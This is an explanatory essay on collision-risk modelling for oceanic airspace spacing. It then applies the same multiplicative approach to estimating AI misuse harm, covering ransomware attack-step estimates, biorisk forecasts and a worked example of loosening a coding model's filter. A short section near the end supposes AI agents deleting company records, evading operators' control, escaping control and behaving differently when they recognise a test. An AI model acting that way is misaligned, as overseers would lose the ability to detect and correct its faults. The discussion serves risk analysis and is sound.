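The hardest term in the lateral formula is Py. Analysts start from f(y), the distribution of sideways errors, which gives the relative frequency of aircraft at a distance y from their assigned track. For two tracks a distance S apart, the overlap function

C(S) = ∫ f(y) f(y − S) dy

adds up all the ways that both aircraft can end up at the same sideways position. It is a chance per nautical mile, so multiplying it by twice the width of an aircraft gives Py ≈ 2λy × C(S).

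According to the FAA's *Considerations on Collision Risk Analysis for Decision Making in the North Atlantic* (1981), the planners fitted the observed errors with a double double exponential distribution:

f(y) = (1 − q)/(2a) × e^(−|y|/a) + q/(2b) × e^(−|y|/b).

The first part is ordinary error, with a typical size a of a few miles. The second part is blunders, which make up a small share q of flying but have a much larger typical size b. Both parts fall away exponentially on either side of the track. With this distribution, the overlap function is

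C(S) = (1 − q)² × (a + S)/(4a²) × e^(−S/a)
+ q² × (b + S)/(4b²) × e^(−S/b)
+ q(1 − q) × (b × e^(−S/b) − a × e^(−S/a))/(b² − a²).

The first line covers pairs in which both aircraft make ordinary errors, the second covers pairs in which both blunder, and the third covers pairs in which only one does. The FAA reported that, with the occupancy and speeds the planners had agreed on, 60-mile spacing would meet the target of 0.2 accidents per 10 million hours if C(60) was no more than 6.45 × 10⁻⁶. For aircraft 45 metres wide, that limit corresponds to about a 3 in 10 million chance of sideways overlap.

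To see which errors matter, suppose ordinary errors are typically 3 nautical miles, blunders are typically 30 nautical miles, and one flight in a thousand involves a blunder.

| Case | C(60) | Percentage of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 71 |
| Ordinary errors half the size | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 70 |
| Blunders twice as common | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 141 |
| No blunders at all | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.06 |

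Nearly all the risk comes from pairs in which one aircraft has blundered and the other is roughly where it should be. Airlines could spend heavily to halve their everyday error and still reduce the risk by less than 1 percent. The FAA could therefore use the approximation C(S) ≈ 2f(S). The risk depends on how often an aircraft is a full track spacing out of place, and the factor of 2 is there because either aircraft in the pair can stray.

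The shape of the curve matters as much as its width. The errors in the first row have a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of about 4.4 nautical miles. A bell curve with the same standard deviation would give a C(60) of around 10⁻²¹, which is smaller by a factor of several million billion. The two curves look similar near the track, where nearly all the observations are, so an analyst with data on only a few hundred flights could easily choose the wrong one.

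### The RVSM calculation

Vertical risk needs fewer terms when aircraft fly in opposite directions along the same route at adjacent levels. Analysts can count how often aircraft pass, and that count replaces the occupancy and the speed along the track. ICAO used three numbers:

- **2.5 passings per flight hour.** An ICAO panel based this on the average across three adjacent control centres handling a region's busiest traffic, and meant it to leave room for growth.
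- **A 0.058 chance that a passing pair overlap sideways.** This follows from the formula Py(0) = λy/(σ√2), where σ is the standard deviation of sideways error. With an aircraft width of 45 metres and a σ of 550 metres, 45/(550 × 1.414) = 0.058.
- **A 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ chance that the pair have lost their 1,000 feet of vertical separation.** This is about 1 in 59 million.

Their product is

2.5 × 0.058 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour,

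which is the target for technical risk. The match is not a discovery about real aircraft. The panel fixed the target and the first two numbers, then solved for the third, so 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ is what aircraft have to achieve. Whether they do achieve it is a separate question, and ICAO describes this probability as the most difficult of the three to estimate.

The short calculation also leaves out pairs that drift together sideways or vertically while they are alongside each other. Aircraft flying in opposite directions are alongside for about 0.19 seconds, and including this drift adds only about 4 percent to the calculated risk. An aircraft overtaking another while flying 20 knots faster stays alongside for nearly nine seconds, leaving much more time for them to drift together. ICAO therefore counts one passing in the same direction as equivalent to about 2.6 in opposite directions.

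**Doubling the traffic.** If twice as many aircraft use the route, each one meets twice as many others. The passing rate rises to 5 an hour and the risk to

5 × 0.058 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁹,

about twice the target. To return to the target, planners must halve one of the three factors. They can spread the traffic over more routes so that aircraft pass less often. They can halve the chance of losing vertical separation, to 8.5 × 10⁻⁹, with better altimeters and autopilots. Or they can cut the chance of sideways overlap to 0.029, which strangely requires aircraft to follow their routes half as accurately.

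ICAO permits trade-offs of this kind but never lets the vertical probability exceed 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, however light the traffic is. It also urges great care in using any margin below that figure. Aircraft that join later have to meet only the 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ standard, so a region that had filled its airspace because its fleet was unusually good could exceed the target even if everyone followed the rules.

### Testing the assumptions

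Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary instrument error, since a faulty altimeter doesn't push an aircraft off its track. But in an emergency such as a loss of cabin pressure, a crew may turn off the route and descend within the same minute. Multiplying the two probabilities would then understate how often an aircraft is off both its track and its assigned altitude.

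The planners also assumed that navigation was equally accurate all along the track. They needed this assumption because radar on the far shore could observe aircraft only as they left the ocean, and analysts treated those measurements as typical of the whole crossing. By 1981 the data had begun to cast doubt on this. Some crews entered a wrong waypoint, one of the coordinates that define the route, so their error was large near that point and smaller elsewhere. There was a long dispute over whether to average such a risk over the whole crossing.

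The same data contained evidence of a second peak in the errors at about 60 miles, from aircraft flying the neighbouring track by mistake. The double double exponential has no such peak. The peak matters a great deal because an aircraft on the wrong track stays in line with the traffic there, whereas an ordinary blunder carries an aircraft across the next track and out the other side. If a share r of flights follow the wrong track with ordinary accuracy, they add r/(4a) to C(60). With a at 3 miles, one such flight in 13,000 would be enough to reach the limit. It would take about 18 times as many of the wandering blunders in the earlier example to do the same.

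Another simplification is that nobody intervenes. Reich's model describes airspace without radar, in which two aircraft on a collision course simply collide. Sherry, Shortle and colleagues (2023), in *Review of Current State of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Other Advanced Techniques*, write the probability of a collision as a chain of three factors:

1. the chance that two aircraft are heading for a loss of separation
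2. the chance that such a pair would go on to hit each other if nobody acted
3. the chance that every safety barrier then fails, including the controller and the collision-avoidance equipment on board

The original model in effect sets the last factor to one. This was nearly true over the open ocean in the 1960s, but it can greatly exaggerate the risk in radar airspace. Analysts who use a smaller number must justify it.

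Leaving human mistakes out of the RVSM calculation understates the risk. A pilot who climbs to the wrong level causes a far larger height error than any working altimeter. ICAO does not expect closer spacing to make such mistakes more frequent, but closer spacing can make them more dangerous. When levels were 2,000 feet apart, an aircraft that climbed 1,000 feet too far ended up between two streams of traffic. Under RVSM, levels are 1,000 feet apart, so the same mistake puts the aircraft into the stream above.

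Monitoring agencies therefore calculate operational risk separately. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency describes how a group of specialists reads each report of a large height deviation and estimates how many minutes the aircraft spent at a level where controllers were not protecting it, or how many levels it crossed. In one of the agency's training exercises, controllers expect an aircraft at flight level 310, but it arrives at 330 because the neighbouring centre changed the aircraft's level without telling them. They discover this about a minute later.

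Even one minute at the wrong level adds a lot of risk. Suppose the aircraft meets oncoming traffic there 1.25 times an hour, half the earlier rate because it is now among the traffic of only one neighbouring level, and that half of the aircraft in line with it overlap it in height. The chance of a collision in that minute is 1.25 × 0.058 × 0.5 ÷ 60, or about 6 in 10,000. Since a collision counts as two accidents, that minute uses up the operational risk allowance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for nearly half a million flight hours.

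Analysts add the two kinds of risk and compare the total with 5 × 10⁻⁹. For 2024, the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency calculated a total of 0.92 × 10⁻⁹ for the airspace it monitors around Australia, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Nauru. Six cases in which one control centre failed to coordinate properly with the next contributed almost a third of the operational risk. An estimate that depends on so few events can change sharply from one year to the next, even if nothing about the airspace has changed.

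### How accurate navigation can raise the risk

In the formula Py(0) = λy/(σ√2), the sideways error σ is in the denominator, so two aircraft that have lost their vertical separation on the same route are less likely to collide if their navigation is less accurate. ICAO calls this effect paradoxical. Because of it, ICAO's check on sideways accuracy requires the measured scatter to be larger than 550 metres, whereas a newcomer would expect an upper limit.

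Satellite navigation is much more accurate than that. If σ falls to 55 metres, the simple formula gives 0.58, but it is a poor approximation when the error is about as small as the aircraft. An exact calculation with the same distribution gives about 0.50. The technical risk becomes 2.5 × 0.50 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than eight times the target, even though every aircraft holds its height as well as before. The risk from an aircraft that flies the neighbouring track by mistake also rises, because the term r/(4a) grows as ordinary error shrinks.

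Aviation authorities deliberately restore some of the scatter through a procedure called strategic lateral offset, which lets pilots on many oceanic routes fly along the centreline or up to 2 nautical miles to the right of it. Suppose each crew picks 0, 1 or 2 miles at random. Aircraft flying in opposite directions move to opposite sides of the route, so two of them are in line only if both crews choose the centreline, which happens one time in nine. The chance of sideways overlap falls from 0.50 to 0.056, and the risk returns to slightly below the target. Two aircraft flying in the same direction are in line whenever their crews choose the same offset, so their risk falls only to a third of what it would be without offsets.

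The offsets use almost no extra fuel, and they also help with errors that nobody thought to model, such as a misheard altitude. They keep most of the benefit of accurate navigation, because a pilot who chooses a 1-mile offset still flies it precisely and stays well clear of other tracks.

### Counting events instead, and keeping the model simple

In 2003 Brooker proposed an event-based alternative to Reich's approach. An analyst estimates how often an aircraft crosses a neighbouring track, then works out the chance that it hits another aircraft there. Reich's approach instead uses the fraction of the time that two aircraft overlap sideways.

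As a rough example, an aircraft strays across the next track at 50 knots, through traffic whose speed along the track differs from its own by 20 knots. If each aircraft is treated as a box 45 metres long and wide, the stray aircraft will hit any other at an overlapping height within a stretch of track about 126 metres long. With Sheil's lateral occupancy of 0.378, each neighbouring track has on average 0.189 aircraft in 240 miles. If half of these are at an overlapping height, the chance of a collision per crossing is about 1 in 37,000. The target of 0.2 accidents per 10 million hours then permits one crossing in roughly every 2,700 flight hours.

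An airline or a controller can understand and observe that last number. An event model also makes it easier to treat different mistakes separately, for example by giving an aircraft with a wrong waypoint a different path from one with a failed instrument. But the model still needs data on rare errors, and an analyst has to decide what path a straying aircraft follows when radar may have recorded only the end of it.

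Other researchers have studied collision risk in more detail. *Collision risk quantification for pairs of recorded aircraft trajectories*, a 2023 paper, criticises measures based only on the moment two aircraft are closest, because they ignore the rest of the flight paths. Its model scores recorded pairs, which helps identify the encounters that produce the risk, something Reich's averages cannot do. Sherry and colleagues drew on more than 70 papers about collision risk near airports and listed twelve functions that such models may include, among them weather, radar error, radio communication and the controller's ability to notice a conflict.

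Each of these additions makes a model more realistic but also adds quantities that someone has to measure. The FAA argued in 1981 for expressing the relationships as simply as possible, with inputs that analysts could estimate from available data, and for leaving the model unchanged so that successive results could be compared. This is the better policy for approving a spacing. If a team adds to its model a controller who catches 99 percent of errors, its risk estimate falls by a factor of a hundred, and the decision may then depend on whether the true figure is 99 or 90 percent. Detailed models are more useful for finding where the danger comes from and what would reduce it.

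A simple model can still understate risk. The panel's forecast of 550 metres of sideways scatter was sensible when it was chosen, but satellite navigation now keeps aircraft closer to the centre of their routes, so the figure makes collisions look less likely than they are. Someone has to keep checking the inputs even if the formula stays the same.

### Halving the vertical spacing again

In *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, a study from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues (2025) used this kind of calculation to examine whether measuring height by satellite would allow the 1,000-foot minimum to be halved. Satellite navigation, unlike pressure altimeters, does not become less accurate as an aircraft climbs. Halving the minimum would double the number of available levels and let more aircraft fly near their most efficient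 height. The researchers found that technical risk could in theory meet the target, by a small margin.

The margin covers only how well aircraft hold their height. *Analysis of the wake vortex encounter risk under reduced vertical separation* (Bauer and Koloschin, 2025) examines a different danger, the turbulent air that sinks behind a large aircraft. In a simulation of two full days of European traffic, 500-foot spacing made encounters with this turbulence three to four times as likely.

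Collision-avoidance equipment also poses an unresolved problem. It warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined the alerts that arise in the United States when aircraft pass 500 or 1,000 feet apart. Some aviation organisations already wanted fewer of the alerts they considered unnecessary. If cruising levels were 500 feet apart, a needless instruction to climb could send an aircraft into traffic at the level above.

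Boshuizen and colleagues also list legal liability for satellite signals and deliberate interference as obstacles. Interference can block the signals (jamming) or replace them with false ones (spoofing), and it is particularly difficult to handle in the collision risk model because it can affect every aircraft in a region at once. Crews who lost the signal could go back to their pressure altimeters, but their limited accuracy is the main reason for the present 1,000-foot minimum, and the aircraft would already be flying 500 feet apart.

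## Estimating the harm from a looser AI restriction

Analysts cannot estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so they divide the event into parts, estimate each part and multiply the estimates, as the North Atlantic planners did for collisions. Most published models of this kind deal with misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.

### How the models work

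*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step procedure. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and borrowed many of their techniques from nuclear power and other hazardous industries.

1. Choose a few scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and method. There are far too many possible attacks to model them all.
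2. Split each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step of the attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose tests of AI ability whose scores might indicate how much a system would help an attacker.
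5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times, which produces a spread of possible harms.

The formula underneath is

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

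It has much the same form as the RVSM calculation, with attempts in place of passings.

### A ransomware example

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Its fullest example is a ransomware scenario with ten criminal groups of about ten people each. A group breaks into the network of a small or medium-sized company, copies its data, encrypts the originals, and demands money to unlock them and keep the copies private.

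The researchers took the steps of the attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimated how often each step would succeed without AI.

| Step | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a flaw in an internet-facing system | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run the group's own code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
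| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather valuable data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the company's files | 80% | 60–90% |
| All nine | 6.4% | |

Each figure assumes that the previous step succeeded, so analysts can multiply the figures even if the steps are not independent. In the collision model, multiplying is valid only if the factors are independent.

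The number of attempts was harder to estimate because criminals rarely report failed attacks. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Divided among an estimated 3,000 people working in ransomware, that would be more than 160,000 attempts each, so the figure probably included every phishing email or automated scan. The researchers instead made three estimates of a group's serious attempts per year: 150 based on the group's likely capacity, 350 based on reports of successful attacks, and 400 based on the income a group would need to stay motivated. They settled on 200.

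For damage, they estimated that 30 percent of victims pay an average of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000. The baseline is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

As a check, they scaled up the scenario's ransom payments from 100 people to all 3,000. This gave about $600 million a year, fairly close to a published estimate of $813 million for all ransoms paid in 2024. The check is helpful, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model.

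### Linking test scores to damage

To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues used two tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They would ask an expert, for instance, how often the break-in would succeed if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given BountyBench task and all the easier ones.

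Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached answered such questions for the ransomware scenario. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. With ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 of these judgements. One expert, apparently having overlooked the baseline, gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same answer at every level of ability.

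Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. After multiplication, the increase in total damage based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones.

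The simulated experts' results for ransomware were:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A system that solves the hardest tasks used from both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The baseline of $102 million is a product of single best guesses, whereas the table describes a simulated distribution with a long upper tail, whose average is well above its most likely value. The $1 million difference between the baseline and the first row therefore doesn't measure how much damage AI added. When the researchers compared averages, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

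In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the upper tail lowers an average even if nothing else changes, so part of the fall comes from a flaw in the method. The researchers advised against using their exact figures for decisions, and the 200-fold range in the first row supports that advice.

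### From AI in general to one restriction

Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full use of the AI system, either by evading its safeguards or by modifying a model with published weights. Their results therefore describe the harm from AI without effective restrictions. A developer deciding whether to loosen a filter needs to know how much of that harm the filter now prevents. The researchers suggested adding the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards as another factor, but did not estimate it.

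In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues multiply the harm from AI by a factor that depends on who can use the system. The factor is 1 if anyone can use it through the developer's public service, less than 1 if only approved customers can, and potentially more than 1 if the weights are public. They chose these values for illustration and acknowledge that this part of their model has the weakest evidence. It is also the part that matters most when someone proposes to change a restriction.

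The baseline harm can be almost as uncertain. One estimate puts the worldwide damage from cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. If a looser restriction increased cybercrime by 1 percent, the added harm would be $5 billion a year based on the worldwide estimate and $166 million based on the FBI figure.

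### A worked example

Suppose a developer's coding model refuses to write programs that exploit software flaws. The filter frustrates security staff who want to test their own networks, so the developer considers relaxing it. All the numbers here are illustrative. Criminals using the model make 2,000 serious attempts a year, of which 6 percent succeed with the present filter and 7 percent would succeed with the looser one. Each success causes $0.8 million in damage. The expected added harm is

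2,000 × (0.07 − 0.06) × $0.8 million = $16 million a year.

Suppose the number of attempts and the one-point increase in success could each be ten times too high or too low. If both are too high, the added harm is $160,000. If both are too low, it is $1.6 billion, or 10,000 times as much.

The two errors are unlikely to both be that large and in the same direction. If analysts are 90 percent sure that each input is within its range, the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and being ten times too high is as likely as being ten times too low, then the 90 percent range for the added harm is about $0.6 million to $415 million. The average is about $110 million, seven times the central estimate, because multiplying the harm by ten adds far more dollars than dividing it by ten removes.

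If the developer had agreed to a limit of $50 million, the central estimate would be within the limit, but the average would exceed it. The true figure would have about a 28 percent chance of being over the limit. The parties would need to agree which of these numbers counts before anyone does the calculation. Otherwise, the developer could choose whichever one allows the change.

More evidence can also change whether the looser restriction meets the limit. If a trial confirmed the one-point increase to within a factor of two, the central estimate would still be $16 million, but the average would fall to about $47 million, which is low enough to meet it.

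### Forecasts of biological misuse

There are no yearly statistics on biological attacks comparable to those for ransomware, and Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit. Williams, Righetti and colleagues instead collected forecasts of the risk for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). They asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people who had done well in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then asked how the answer would change if AI had reached certain abilities, and if certain safeguards were in place.

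The median answers from the experts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

| Assumption | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
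| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of frontier models private and prevent users from evading the filters, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. But governments control half of these measures, so the result cannot show what would happen if one developer weakened one filter.

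The value of that reduction depends heavily on how many people the epidemic would kill. If it killed 100,000, the minimum that counted in the survey, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. A simple model in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* happens to use a change of the same size, with AI raising the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The added harm in that model is 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

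Most respondents had expected AI to match top virologists on a virology test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If a high score on that test led directly to more danger, the risk should have been several times higher than they had forecast.

A laboratory trial suggested the opposite. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without their safety filters. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference well within what chance could produce. But the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate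 steps.

Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median predictions were 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help a novice at the bench, though they had underestimated how soon it would do well on a written test. After they learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

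They also said how they would revise their estimates after a future trial with newer models. If 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the others succeeded, the median estimate would rise to 0.7 percent. Asking this in advance is useful because it commits people to an interpretation before they see the data. The estimate still rests on opinion, though, and the record of actual epidemics can hardly correct it, because even if the true risk were 1.5 percent a year, there would be a 47 percent chance of fifty years without such an epidemic.

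### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

A pilot who strays off track is not looking for the place where a collision is most likely. An attacker does look for the weakest safeguard, so a looser filter can attract more attempts as well as making each more likely to succeed. If attempts in the worked example rose from 2,000 to 2,500, the added harm would be

2,500 × 0.07 × $0.8 million − 2,000 × 0.06 × $0.8 million = $44 million,

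nearly three times the earlier figure. Some of those attackers would have moved from another developer's model, so the harm to the world would rise by less. Attackers also change their methods. Murray and colleagues point out that the Cl0p ransomware group, once known for both stealing and encrypting data, now increasingly only steals it. Defenders adapt too, but the researchers left this out because they expected attackers to adopt AI sooner.

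AI systems also change much faster than aircraft do. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench tasks, and by the autumn of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent. A round of expert judgement can take months, and the system may have a successor by then. Linking the estimates to test scores partly solves this, since analysts can look up a new system's score without consulting the experts again. But once a system solves every task, analysts cannot use the test to distinguish it from a much more capable one.

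Copies of one AI model also share the same faults, whereas two aircraft usually make their navigation errors independently. Suppose 100 attackers a year try to get past a filter, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success. On average one succeeds each year, and there is a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Now suppose instead that each year there is a 1 percent chance that someone finds and shares a trick that works for all 100. The average is still one success a year, but about 99 years in 100 would have none, and the other would have 100.

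Finally, experts can estimate how strong the link between a test score and harm is overall, but they can't derive it from a physical law. In aviation, the width of an aircraft and the spread of its position errors determine how often two aircraft overlap, and the same formula will hold next year. The link between a Cybench score and a company's losses depends on the choices of criminals, the habits of the company's staff and the price of ransomware.

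### Whether rough numbers help

These weaknesses support the objection that the whole exercise makes guesses look like measurements. A median of 0.3 percent looks fairly definite, but the middle half of the forecasters Parry and colleagues first surveyed gave answers from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. A developer that wanted to loosen a restriction could choose defensible inputs from the favourable end of each range and produce a total that looks safe.

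The main reply is that somebody has to decide about the restriction anyway. A committee that judges the added risk to be "low" is also assuming how many attackers there are and how likely they are to succeed, but outsiders cannot examine those assumptions. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas anyone can compare a predicted tenfold rise with the next year's losses. Publishing the numbers also lets people see where they disagree. A reader who thinks ransomware groups make 400 attempts a year instead of 200 can see that the baseline should double.

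Some of the benefit comes before anyone estimates any numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives the example of an attack in which people without AI nearly always fail at one step, such as working through a large body of code. A developer that knew this could test whether its system helps with that step and concentrate its safeguards there.

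The reply is convincing when the model is used to compare options. If a developer is choosing between two filters, an error in the damage per attack affects both estimates equally, so it does not change which filter is better, though it can change whether either one meets a fixed limit. Rough models are therefore good enough to rank safeguards and decide what to measure next, but not to show that an AI system meets a numerical target, as can be done for an airspace.

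Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list what the field would have to resolve. They group the questions under five headings, and the cyber model has an example of each:

- **Structure.** Analysts have to decide which kinds of data to use and whether to combine several models. The cyber model links each quantity to a single test, although several abilities may matter at once.
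- **Scope and detail.** Nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, and adding more would require many more estimates.
- **Evidence and expert judgement.** Human and simulated experts gave very different totals, and there was no true answer against which to check them.
- **Validation and updating.** Someone has to test the model, keep track of its assumptions and notice when one stops being true.
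- **Governance.** It is unsettled who should build the models, who should check them and how much they should publish.

Jackson and colleagues found the technical questions hard to separate from the institutional ones. They recommend independent evaluation, different levels of disclosure for different audiences, and institutions that can maintain a risk model over time, as the North Atlantic planning group did.

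### Harm without an attacker

Harm from misuse is easier to model, because analysts know roughly what an attacker wants and which steps the attack requires. It is much harder to model harm from an AI system's unintended actions, such as a software agent deleting a company's records or evading its operators' control. Traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers can list the ways a system might fail. As Jackson and colleagues explain, AI systems work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and their output can hide failures.

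An analyst could start with a similar formula, multiplying the number of tasks by the chance of a harmful action, the chance that nobody stops it, and the damage. This may work well for small accidents, since companies can count deleted files and failed updates. There is no baseline for a system escaping control, because that has never happened on a large scale. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* notes that such estimates must depend heavily on expert judgement. Extrapolating from small accidents would help only if the large ones had the same causes. Studying a system that deletes files through carelessness may reveal little about one that deliberately conceals its actions.

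The chance that nobody stops the action is also difficult to estimate. A capable AI system might behave differently when it recognises a test, which could make its faults harder to find than an altimeter's. Analysts would need to know this chance most of all, because removing a human operator changes it directly.

Automated AI research presents another problem, because a system that speeds up AI development may cause no damage itself but could make cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control more likely by producing more capable systems sooner. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose measuring the rate of AI progress, establishing its usual trend, and checking whether a new system causes a break from it, instead of estimating the harm. A developer or regulator can observe the rate of progress but cannot compare it with a limit on deaths or damage. Faster progress would also make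 every other estimate go out of date sooner, since the experts' judgements about attackers would apply to systems that had already been replaced.

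## Turning the target into requirements that can be tested

A risk estimate needs measurable inputs. Aviation planners worked backwards from the target to limits on navigation and height errors, then looked for those errors in real traffic. They could not check the target by counting collisions, because an airspace that exactly met the North Atlantic lateral target would have roughly one collision every 150 years.

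The FAA did not show how it reached its figure of 160 million accident-free hours for 50 percent confidence, which is over twice the 69 million that a simple calculation gives. It may have allowed for one collision, because at the target rate the chance of having no more than one falls to 50 percent after about 168 million hours. The FAA's figures in years are also rough. One collision in 150 years implies about 670,000 flight hours a year, but 160 million hours in 400 years implies only 400,000.

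### The lateral specification

The 1975 specification for 60-mile spacing had three limits:

- The standard deviation of sideways error must be less than 6.3 nautical miles.
- Aircraft must spend less than 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ of flight time 30 miles or more off track, or about 32 minutes in 1,000 hours.
- They must spend less than 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of flight time between 50 and 70 miles off track, or about 8 minutes in 1,000 hours.

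The 50-to-70-mile limit follows from the collision risk model in a few steps. The 60-mile spacing met the target if the overlap function C(60), which is roughly 2f(60), was no more than 6.45 × 10⁻⁶. Here f(60) is the share of flight time per mile at 60 miles to one side of the track. The condition becomes

f(60) ≤ 3.225 × 10⁻⁶ per mile.

Hardly any aircraft will be exactly 60 miles off, so the planners used a band from 50 to 70 miles. There is one such band on each side of the track, which makes 40 miles in all. If f(y) is fairly flat across each band, the permitted share of flight time is

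40 × 3.225 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.29 × 10⁻⁴,

or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ after rounding.

The 30-mile limit took more work, because different mixtures of ordinary errors and blunders can produce the same risk. The planners examined mixtures that exactly met the target and looked for the one with the least time spent 30 miles or more off track. If blunders make up a share q of flying and have a typical size b, then C(60) is roughly (q/b) × e^(−60/b), and the share of time beyond 30 miles is roughly q × e^(−30/b). Setting C(60) to its limit gives

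share of time beyond 30 miles = 6.45 × 10⁻⁶ × b × e^(30/b).

| Typical size of a blunder (b) | Share of flying with blunders that just meets the target | Share of time 30 miles or more off track |
|---|---|---|
| 15 miles | 0.53% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 miles | 0.14% | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 60 miles | 0.11% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The minimum is at 30 miles, so an airspace below 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ meets the target whatever the typical size of its blunders, provided its errors follow the assumed kind of curve.

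The limit on standard deviation has a different purpose. Suppose ordinary errors are typically 3 miles and blunders 30 miles, as in the earlier example, and compare two airspaces:

| | Limit | Blunders on 1 flight in 1,000 | Blunders on 2 flights in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 6.3 miles | 4.4 miles | 4.6 miles |
| Time 30 miles or more off track | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
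| Time 50 to 70 miles off track | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

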